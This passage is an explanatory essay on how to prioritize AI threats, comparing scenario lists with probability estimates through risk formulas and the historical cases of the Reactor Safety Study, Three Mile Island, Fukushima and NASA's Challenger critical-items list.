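# Scenario brainstorming and probability estimates as ways to prioritize AI threats

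## Two ways to choose which AI threats get attention

AI threat prioritization means deciding which of the harms that AI could cause should get staff, money and research time first. Governments, AI companies, funders and safety teams all do it, though few use the name. They have many harms to choose from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier review that collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. Some of these harms, such as deepfake fraud, happen every day. Others, such as a pandemic started with the help of AI, have never happened, so there are no past cases to show how often to expect them.

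A team with eight people and one year of funding cannot work on all 24 threats. It can describe how things could go wrong and decide through discussion which scenarios worry it most. Or it can estimate the likelihood and size of each harm and rank the threats by the result. Official guidance leans towards estimates. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, an organization ranks its risks by expected harm (impact weighted by likelihood) and spends in proportion to it.

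### What a threat list gives

A threat list is a set of scenarios or hazards written down without probabilities. A scenario here means a description of how a starting event leads to harm.

Many lists come from hazard analysis, a structured procedure for finding the ways a system could cause harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how the older engineering techniques carry over to AI. An analyst who draws a fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through its possible causes. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is a disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election, and the causes include convincing personalized fakes together with human reviewers who fail to spot them. The analyst can then identify the smallest combinations of failures that would be enough to produce the harm. An event tree works forwards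 from an event to its possible consequences. It might start with the release of a model that can write convincing phishing schemes, then branch on whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences catch the attacks, and whether the attacks reach the power grid. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component of a system can fail and what follows.

Unlike these procedures, red-team ideation doesn't need a system that someone can describe in parts. It asks people to think as an attacker, or as a failing system, to find new threats. For example, a team might ask a fraud investigator how to use a cloned voice to rob a hospital's payroll office. The answers depend heavily on who takes part, and the team can never know it has finished.

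Scenario planning means writing several different futures and testing plans against each, usually without saying how likely each one is. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace it to the RAND Corporation after the Second World War, where the physicist Herman Kahn wanted a substitute for experience because there had been no nuclear wars between two armed powers to learn from. Businesses later gave the method its familiar form, in which planners pick two critical uncertainties, take the extremes of each and describe the four resulting worlds.

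Four scenarios are manageable, but AI has more than two uncertainties. Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain features of the future and 47 possible values between them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. To cut that number to four, Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on how each feature would turn out and looked for clusters in the answers. The scenario exercise therefore needed forecasts to decide which four scenarios to write.

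### What a probability estimate gives

When a harm happens often, an estimate of its probability can start from a count of past cases. For example, insurers can count ransomware claims, and next year's number will probably be similar to this year's unless something changes.

When analysts have only partial data, they build a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 50 groups make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI help raises the success rate to 10%, the expected damage doubles. This increase in success is called uplift, a term that also covers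 greater reach or more attempts. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) applies the same idea to a whole system. The analyst lists accident sequences, gives each a probability and a consequence, and adds up the risks.

When there is hardly any data, the remaining option is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities or ranges from experts. Saeri and colleagues ran a large elicitation in late 2025. Their 272 experts anonymously rated the 24 groups of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. Assuming that organizations add no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

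That does not narrow the choice much. The definition of catastrophe is also loose, since it covers both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion. Even if a life is valued at only $1 million, the deaths are ten times worse than the financial loss. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A second set of answers, in which the experts assumed that organizations adopt pragmatic safeguards, is more useful for a funder. Under that assumption, only five risks stayed above 10%. The gap between the two sets is a rough measure of how much the safeguards would reduce each risk, although the experts did not say what the safeguards would cost.

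### The set of triplets

The standard way to put lists and estimates in one frame comes from two nuclear engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

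R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. So a threat list is a risk estimate with the probabilities left out.

Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of confidence, as distinct from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials. Someone who gives a scenario a probability of 0.632 is as confident in it as in drawing a winning ticket from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 tickets, 632 of which are winners. Under this definition, an analyst can meaningfully assign a probability to something that has never happened. When analysts are unsure of the number, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends giving a range of possible frequencies, with a probability for each, instead of a single figure.

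Under this definition, people can assign a probability *p* only to a scenario *s* that someone has written down, so the panel of 272 experts could rate only the 24 groups it was given. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any written list is finite, and that the danger lies in what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick reply that every alternative to a reactor has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness cannot count against reactors alone. They also suggest adding a row N + 1, a catch-all category for everything the list leaves out, and giving it a probability like any other row.

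They can do so with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. By definition, nothing in the catch-all category has happened yet, or it would have its own row. This absence is evidence, and when the record without surprises is long, the theorem gives the row a low probability. The reasoning is sound, but AI does not have a long record. If unlisted accidents happened once a decade on average, a five-year period would still pass without one about 61% of the time, so five years without one would be only weak evidence that they are rare.

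Scenario brainstorming also depends on probability estimates, at least once money is involved. A team that splits its budget evenly over a ten-item list has treated the items as equally good buys, while one that starts at the top and works down has ranked them. Neither team has written down a probability, but both have acted as if they had some, and the rough values can be inferred.

### Where the next unit of effort goes

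To rank threats for spending, a team needs one more number than Kaplan and Garrick's three, namely how much of the risk an additional unit of effort removes. The next unit (a month of one researcher's time, say) should go where this product is largest:

probability × loss × share of the risk removed per unit

The product of the first two terms is the expected loss. *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook from TU Delft, gives this product as an often-used definition of risk. The following invented example has three threats, with losses in any common unit.

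| Threat | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Share removed per unit | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| B | 1% | 100 | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

C comes first, even though B and C have the same expected loss. Ranking by expected loss would also put A far behind B, although a unit of effort achieves as much on either. A team that spent in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, would give B as much as C and prevent less harm with the same money. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction Opportunities* (Cox, 2012) measured the difference in simulations. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the greatest possible reduction at all but the smallest budgets. Simple formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as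 60%, even under conditions that Cox chose to favour them.

The tie between B and C also shows why Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence. One is a moderate loss that comes once in a hundred tries, and the other is a huge loss that comes once in a thousand. A team may reasonably care about that difference, which is lost when probability and consequence are multiplied into one number.

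Now suppose that C's probability is ten times too high, and the true figure is 0.01%. Its true gain per unit is then 0.005, and it comes last. Even if the estimate is only two and a half times too high, and the true figure is 0.04%, C ties with A and B instead of ranking first alone.

This does not mean that a team should ignore C until the number is solid. If it thinks the 0.1% and the 0.01% equally likely to be right, the average gain is 0.0275 and C still comes first. C loses the lead only when the team's confidence in the higher figure drops below one third. (This assumes that the team cares about average results, and about nothing else.)

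The same arithmetic can be used to find the weights implied by a list without probabilities. A team that has never written down a probability might fund B ahead of C because B seems more realistic. If it accepts the losses and shares in the table, that choice makes sense only if B is more than 25 times as likely as C. The team may well believe this, but it has probably never considered the question.

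Neither method assigns any money to threat D, which nobody listed. D might have a probability of 1%, a loss of 1,000 and 5% removed per unit, for a gain of 0.5, ten times that of C. A catch-all row would at least record that something like D may exist, but money for that row could only go to measures that work whatever the cause, such as an incident-response team.

The rule has limits even when the list is complete and the numbers are right. The share removed per unit usually falls as the easy work gets done, so the rule applies only to the next unit, and a team has to recalculate as it goes. Working down a priority list can also conflict with choosing the best set of projects when their uncertain benefits are correlated, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. For example, two monitoring projects that rest on the same assumption about how models reason may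 both deserve a high rank, but both fail if the assumption is wrong.

The rule is also limited for extinction risks because it adds up losses. If any one of several catastrophes would be final, the goal is to survive all of them, and the chance of that is found by multiplying the separate survival chances. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is more than 4% of 80%. In the paper's first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. On average they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. When every catastrophe is improbable, multiplying instead of adding hardly changes the priorities, since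 all the survival chances are close to 1. But for someone who puts the chance of surviving one particular danger at 50%, it doubles the weight that danger should get when dividing the budget.

### The case for each, and how to check a number

The best argument for listing scenarios is that it can reveal a threat nobody has considered, and people can't estimate the probability of a threat they haven't identified. For AI, the available probability estimates may also be poor. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey of AI experts whose answers differed widely and changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, but many AI questions have no such precedents.

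The best argument for numerical estimates is that they make people compare risks and can turn out to be wrong. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that a qualitative assessment describes risks with adjectives, calling one "small" or bigger than another. Murray and colleagues object that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to falsify. If the prediction is ten times more damage and the yearly totals stay flat, someone can go back and find the mistake. They add that numbers let a regulator limit the risk itself, as US aviation rules do by requiring the worst failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI companies' capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger agreed safeguards, apply only to the source of the risk. Touzet and colleagues also favour numbers, but warn that people tend to trust a figure because it looks precise. A tidy diagram can mislead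 too. In experiments with fault trees, people barely noticed that whole branches were missing.

Checking a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 80%, about 80% occur. The political experts whom Tetlock studied fell short of this. As Scoblic and Tetlock report, events that the experts called certain happened only 80% of the time. The Brier score puts a number on such errors. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better:

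- Forecast 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 80%, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Tetlock's overconfident experts would score 0.20 on the events they called certain, or 0.16 if they had said 80% instead. Convergence Analysis reports that the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on a set of yes-or-no questions about AI, only a little better than always answering 50%.

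This kind of check doesn't work for threat C. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 0.1% chance in the coming year, another gives it 0.01%, and the year passes without incident. Their scores are 0.000001 and 0.00000001, both nearly perfect, even though C ranks first with the higher estimate and last with the lower one. Telling which forecaster is more accurate would take thousands of comparable cases.

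Scoblic and Tetlock get around this by breaking a long-range scenario into clusters of short-range questions, each precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman later turned a similar idea into a five-step procedure for RAND and Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. For C, one question might be whether a trial published by the end of next year will show that novices with AI help can complete a particular laboratory procedure. Forecasters' answers to that question can be scored, but deciding how much the result should change the probability of C still takes judgement. The method also produces no questions about D, because the questions come from scenarios that somebody has already written.

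## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Kaplan and Garrick were answering critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, published the study, and engineers often call it WASH-1400, after its report number. Some AI researchers now want to copy nuclear practice. Most estimates of rare disasters go untested for decades, but a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted three and a half years after this study appeared.

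### Safety from a fixed list

Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors without calculating how likely an accident was. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), designers had to assume a fixed set of "design basis" accidents, such as a major break in the cooling system or the loss of power from the grid, and include safety features for each one. Engineers put an accident on this threat list if they judged it credible, and the list took no other account of probability. They judged loss of grid power credible, for example, but not a meteor strike.

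The AEC had tried to do better, but Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts a series of failures. A 1957 study estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people and, after polling experts, put its probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In the 1960s, one estimate put a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while another gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric calculated that the chance of its emergency shutdown system failing was about one in 400 trillion. AEC staff thought one in 1,000 was reasonable, and the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer complained of "fake probabilities". But General Electric also rightly pointed out that the fixed list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

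### How the study reached its number

Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC led a team of about 60 people for three years. The team studied one plant of each main American reactor type, Surry for pressurized-water reactors and Peach Bottom for boiling-water reactors. In both types, the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the core can melt if cooling fails. Since only a melted core could release a large amount of radioactivity, the team looked for all the ways the core could melt.

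The Reactor Safety Study began with event trees. If a large pipe breaks, four things matter, in this order: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment building itself. Each can work or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 paths. Many are impossible because none of the other systems can work without power, and removing those paths cuts the number roughly in half.

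To find the probability of failure at each branch, the team drew fault trees. Power to the safety systems fails if either the alternating-current or the direct-current supply fails, so its probability of failure is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so its probability of failure is the product of those two probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. The team also needed failure rates for the parts at the bottom of each tree, such as pumps and valves. A few hundred reactor-years of experience did not provide enough data, so they also used records from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. The highest plausible value for a rate was typically 10 or 100 times the lowest.

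One short sequence at Surry shows how the pieces fit together. The grid fails about 0.2 times a year. The backup pumps that should then help to remove heat fail with a probability of 0.00015. The chance that nobody restores grid power within about an hour, in time to prevent a melt, is 0.2. Multiplying the three gives:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

That is six core melts per million reactor-years.

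The middle figure, the probability that the backup pumps fail, would be only 0.00004 with the grid working. It is higher without the grid because some of the pumps run on electricity, and Surry's two reactors shared one of the emergency generators. An analyst who treated the failures as independent and used the normal figure would get 1.6 melts per million reactor-years, which is too low by a factor of almost four. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several systems at once. Rasmussen's team considered these failures the most uncertain part of their work.

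In about half of these melts, power would return soon enough for other equipment to limit the release. In the other half, the containment would burst with a probability of about 0.6, so there would be roughly two large releases per million reactor-years. Finally, the team estimated deaths, illness and property damage from 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data.

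Adding up the sequences gave a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 50 per million. This was a surprise because, as Wellock explains, regulators had long assumed about one in a million. But the consequences looked milder than many people had feared. Only about one melt in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year.

The Reactor Safety Study also ranked accidents in a surprising order. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study estimated that small leaks would cause most of the core melts that began with a loss of cooling water at the Surry plant.

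| Size of the hole | Breaks per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ inch to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

Small leaks were ten times as common as large breaks, and the pumps that handled them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. After a large break, operators had to realign the cooling system by hand, and human error accounted for most of the estimated chance that this stage would fail.

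### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Few readers reached the table of leaks. The executive summary said that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. Notes under its graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

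Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the handling of common-cause failures. They also wrote that the study's executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

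They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. The earthquake estimate, for example, depended heavily on how likely two safety systems were to fail together. The study's team assumed that an earthquake as strong as the plant was designed for would disable any one safety system with a probability of 0.001, and that a melt would generally take two such failures. The chance of both was one in a million if the failures were independent, and one in a thousand if they always came together. Lacking better information, the team chose a value midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 30,000. The final estimate for earthquakes was roughly 0.1 melts per million reactor-years.

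On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. It told its staff they could use PRA to compare accident sequences, but not to estimate a system's absolute failure probability unless they had adequate data.

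Relative rankings can be more reliable than absolute probabilities because some errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the team's estimate of the valve failure rate is a fifth of the true rate, and every important sequence includes one valve failure. Every sequence is then five times as likely as the team calculated, and so is the total, but the order stays the same. Other errors can change the order as well as the total. For example, an overlooked common cause of failure matters most for sequences that need several failures.

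Even the ranking of leaks was uncertain. The team said its estimate for the main large-break sequence could be off by a factor of about ten. If the same is true of all large breaks, they could cause 30 core melts per million reactor-years, more than the 20 estimated for small leaks. Even then, designers would have had reason to divide their attention fairly evenly between large breaks and small leaks, which they had not done.

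A ranking can also show where an inexpensive fix would reduce risk. At Surry, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. One could fail without anyone noticing, and if the second then failed, radioactivity would have a path around the containment. The team estimated that this would cause four accidents per million reactor-years and calculated that testing the valves every month would cut that rate by a factor of about 20. The test would reduce the risk by the same proportion even if the true rate were one accident per million reactor-years, or ten. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the affected reactors had already dealt with the problem.

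The NRC had been much slower to act on the broader ranking. Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's research and regulation still did not reflect the importance of small leaks, human error and transients (events such as a power failure that force a reactor to shut down).

### What one accident can show

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the pumps feeding water to the cooling system at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. A maintenance mistake kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The President's Commission that investigated the accident classed this as a small-break loss of coolant. A control room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators, who believed it was shut, turned off pumps that the reactor needed,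 and part of the core melted. The containment held, and people outside received no significant dose of radiation.

The study had not described this exact sequence, and Surry's reactor came from a different manufacturer. But it had put small leaks and operator error near the top of the list, and the accident involved both. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, reported that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and design. The accident strongly supports the study's ranking, but it also shows the limits of what a ranking can achieve, since this one had been available for more than three years and had not changed the regulator's priorities enough.

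The accident was less kind to the total. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core melts was:

400 × 1/20,000 = 0.02

If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt by that date was about 2%. The partial melt counts because the team had treated any melting as a full core melt. One melt in 400 reactor-years is a rate 50 times the study's, but one accident is very little evidence. The usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 70 per reactor-year, and the study's figure is just below that range.

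A fairer test compares two specific rates. One melt in 400 reactor-years is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 20,000. Someone who had thought the lower rate ten times as likely before the accident should therefore have slightly favored the higher rate afterwards, but someone who had thought the lower rate 100 times as likely should still have favored the lower one.

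The Los Alamos laboratory's *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study. However, it used the study's probability for a release of that size, and a small release can also come from an accident without a core melt. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* went further and argued that the study's numerical results were most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, which supports the Lewis group's main complaint.

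Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had a more basic doubt about whether the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. By 1978, commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, a record that could rule out few rates below 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Lowering the estimate from there to 1 in 20,000 depended on the model.

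### Fukushima and the events outside the model

The study discussed tsunamis, which it called tidal waves, only briefly. Coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves anyone could expect, so the team judged the risk negligible and did not estimate it. In effect, they trusted that the design requirement was high enough.

Bartel recounts that the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan came through a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011 with its emergency power working. An unusually large tsunami then knocked out emergency power and vital systems, and three reactor cores melted. The Reactor Safety Study was not meant to cover this plant, but the same reasoning would have missed the danger.

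Rasmussen's team had identified a loss of all power as an important path to a core melt, but they had reached its low probability by multiplying several small numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a wave high enough to disable the grid connection and all the generators comes once in 1,000 years. Because the wave would cause nearly all the necessary failures at once, the rate would be about 1,000 melts per million reactor-years, compared with six for the power-failure sequence at Surry.

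Critics see a pattern in such omissions. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether Fukushima's three reactors count as one event or three. The paper also cites a commonly used PRA figure for large releases, one per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.1 such releases in the history of nuclear power, but two to four have happened.

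Accidents have been more frequent than estimated, but how much more frequent depends on how they are counted. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, was a Soviet design unlike any in the American study. Excluding it and counting Fukushima once leaves two core melts, or one per 5,000 to 7,500 reactor-years. That is about three or four times the study's rate and within the factor of five that the executive summary allowed. If Fukushima counts as three core melts, the rate is five to eight times the study's. For large releases, excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once leaves one event, where the PRA figure implies 0.1. If that figure were right, there would have been about a 10% chance of seeing at least one, so this is a reason to doubt the figure but far from a refutation.

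*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that moderately severe events became less common after Three Mile Island, when plants adopted their own probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), better simulators and better emergency instructions. But the largest losses remained as extreme as before. PRA may have helped reduce the moderate events, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other reforms made at the same time.

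Practitioners defend the original study strongly. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group and later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His case is good for failures that start inside a plant running at full power, but much weaker for fires, earthquakes and floods, which needed years of further work. By 1990 the NRC had published a new PRA of five plants that analysed earthquakes and flooding, so the method can handle external events. But analysts have to include those events and estimate how often they happen, which for floods can mean estimating the frequency of a wave larger than any on record.

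### Fixed requirements with PRA on top

American regulators kept both PRA and fixed requirements. The NRC's 1995 policy calls for using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allow, to complement the fixed requirements. Guidance from 1998 explains how to use PRA when a plant's operator wants to change the terms of the plant's license. PRA has also led to new fixed requirements. The Reactor Safety Study identified the loss of all alternating-current power as important in 1975, and in 1988 the NRC issued a rule requiring plants to be able to cope with it.

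Many of the old requirements remain, partly because the NRC can't replace them quickly, but there is also good reason to keep some of them permanently. In *Supplemental View*, which he wrote as a member of the President's Commission, Pigford argued that Three Mile Island had shown the value of several independent barriers, and that the containment would have protected the public even in a full meltdown. A containment building protects against many accidents that no analyst has listed, so the decision to build one doesn't require a reliable probability. PRA is more useful for decisions such as which valves to test every month.

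## Critical-item lists and probability estimates in the US space programme

American nuclear regulators added probability estimates to their fixed requirements, whereas NASA tried such estimates in the 1960s, gave them up, and relied for about twenty years on lists of the ways a spacecraft could fail. One of those lists included the part whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

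### The Apollo estimate

People usually explain NASA's choice by pointing to a discouraging probability estimate. The NASA engineer Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that an analysis for the Apollo programme put the chance of success at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

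Parts of this story may be legend. The 2002 edition of NASA's own guide to PRA introduces it with "Legend has it" and mentions only a calculation "of some sort". In the 2011 edition, NASA dropped the legend and described the early estimates as disappointingly low and suspect. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) also reports that NASA staff told outside reviewers about an early Apollo decision against numerical probabilities. So NASA almost certainly gave up the estimates, but the 5% figure and the administrator's reason are less certain.

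Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, explains that the figure could have come out so low because the analysts used conservative failure rates for the components. If a spacecraft needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each part works 99.99% of the time, the spacecraft works 90% of the time. If a cautious engineer assumes 99.7% for each part instead, the estimate falls to 5%.

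Apollo did far better than the estimated 5% chance of success per attempt. Astronauts landed on the Moon and came home on six of seven attempts. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million. NASA had made the spacecraft safer after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad, so the estimate may have been less wrong for the earlier design. Still, a bad total was a poor reason to give up the method, because NASA also gave up the ranking of risks that the method could provide. The Reactor Safety Study later produced a useful ranking of accidents even though its total was doubtful.

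### How an item got on the list

NASA turned to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and hazard analysis instead. For the Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, the FMEA worked like this:

1. The contractor for each major part of the Shuttle listed its units and the ways each unit could fail.
2. For each failure, engineers worked out the worst effect it could have on the crew, the vehicle and the mission.
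3. They put the item in a category according to that effect. Criticality 1 meant that the failure could cost the crew or the vehicle. Criticality 1R meant that this could happen only if the backups failed too. Criticality 2 and 2R covered loss of the mission in the same way, and everything else was Criticality 3.
4. Items in the top four categories went on the critical items list. NASA's rules did not allow the Shuttle to fly with such items, so engineers had to redesign them or ask for a waiver.
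5. To get a waiver, engineers wrote a "retention rationale", which is a justification for keeping the item as it was. Review boards then decided whether to accept it.

At no point did anyone have to estimate how likely the failure was.

The FMEA left out software, human error and the Shuttle's main structure, and it traced a failure's effects only as far as the first other subsystem affected. Hazard analysis should have filled these gaps, because it started from dangers to the whole vehicle. But the National Research Council found that analysts often just copied the retention rationales into their hazard reports, and that NASA did not use the reports when deciding on waivers.

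### The booster joint

Workers assembled the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the trouble with these joints to 1977, when the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested a booster case by filling it with water under pressure. Thiokol's engineers had expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. A memo he drafted in January 1978 warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems.

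In November 1980, NASA put the joint on the critical items list as Criticality 1R, which implied that the second ring was a working backup. But the engineers who wrote the entry noted that they did not know whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum. A year later, after the Shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one of the first rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected gas to touch the rings. In December 1982, after more tests, NASA moved the joint to Criticality 1.

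The list now had the right part, failure and consequence, but its retention rationale was one-sided. Its writers pointed out that 18 test and flight motors had worked without a failure, and that 1,076 joints on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket, had passed their tests. They left out the differences between the Titan's joints and the Shuttle's, a failure during a burst test, and the erosion on the second flight. Nobody updated the rationale when later flights came back with more damage.

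On 28 January 1986, after 24 successful Shuttle flights, Challenger took off in much colder weather than on any earlier launch. Engineers had warned against launching. NASA also had data suggesting that temperature affected the erosion, but the rationale did not include these data either. A joint in the right booster leaked, flame reached the external fuel tank, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

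### Thousands of items with the same rank

At the time of the accident, the joint was one of 2,369 items in Criticality 1 and 1R. NASA then tightened the rules for the analysis, and the number rose to 4,686, enough to occupy a manager for more than two working years at one hour per item.

NASA had no formal ranking within these categories. Its managers told the National Research Council that every item could destroy the Shuttle, so all deserved equal treatment. The Council's committee replied that equal treatment could make the Shuttle less safe, because it distracted senior managers from the most likely failures. Before Challenger, 56 Criticality 1 failures had happened in flight on the Orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carries the crew, and none had led to the worst case. The committee contrasted this with nuclear power, where a PRA of a modern plant typically finds several million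 sequences that could melt the core. Only 20 to 50 of them matter much, and five to ten make up 90% of the risk.

The large number of critical items only partly explains the failure to fix the joint. Engineers had objected to the design for years, and NASA had a redesign planned, though with low priority. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, found that managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable. They grew more used to the damage with each flight that came back safely, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The joint got plenty of attention from people who could not stop a launch, but nobody independently judged how dangerous it was compared with everything else, and the waiver process did not require anyone to do so.

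NASA's response to the accident also suggests that the list had little influence on priorities. Soon afterwards, groups of engineers and astronauts submitted their own lists of worries, and a senior board picked 90 items for redesign, testing or analysis before the next flight, a number that later grew to 159. The FMEA or the hazard analysis was the original source for only one of 23 changes to the main engines and four of 48 changes to the Orbiter. Most of the other changes addressed problems that people had known about for a long time. The engineers evidently already had their own ranking of the problems, but managers didn't act on it until after the accident.

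In 1987, NASA told each project manager to name the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. The National Research Council welcomed the idea of a ranking but worried that NASA's exercise might not affect preparations for the next flight. It also recommended that NASA adopt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as soon as possible, without letting numbers replace engineering judgement.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

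Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle existed before the accident, but they differed by a factor of 1,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

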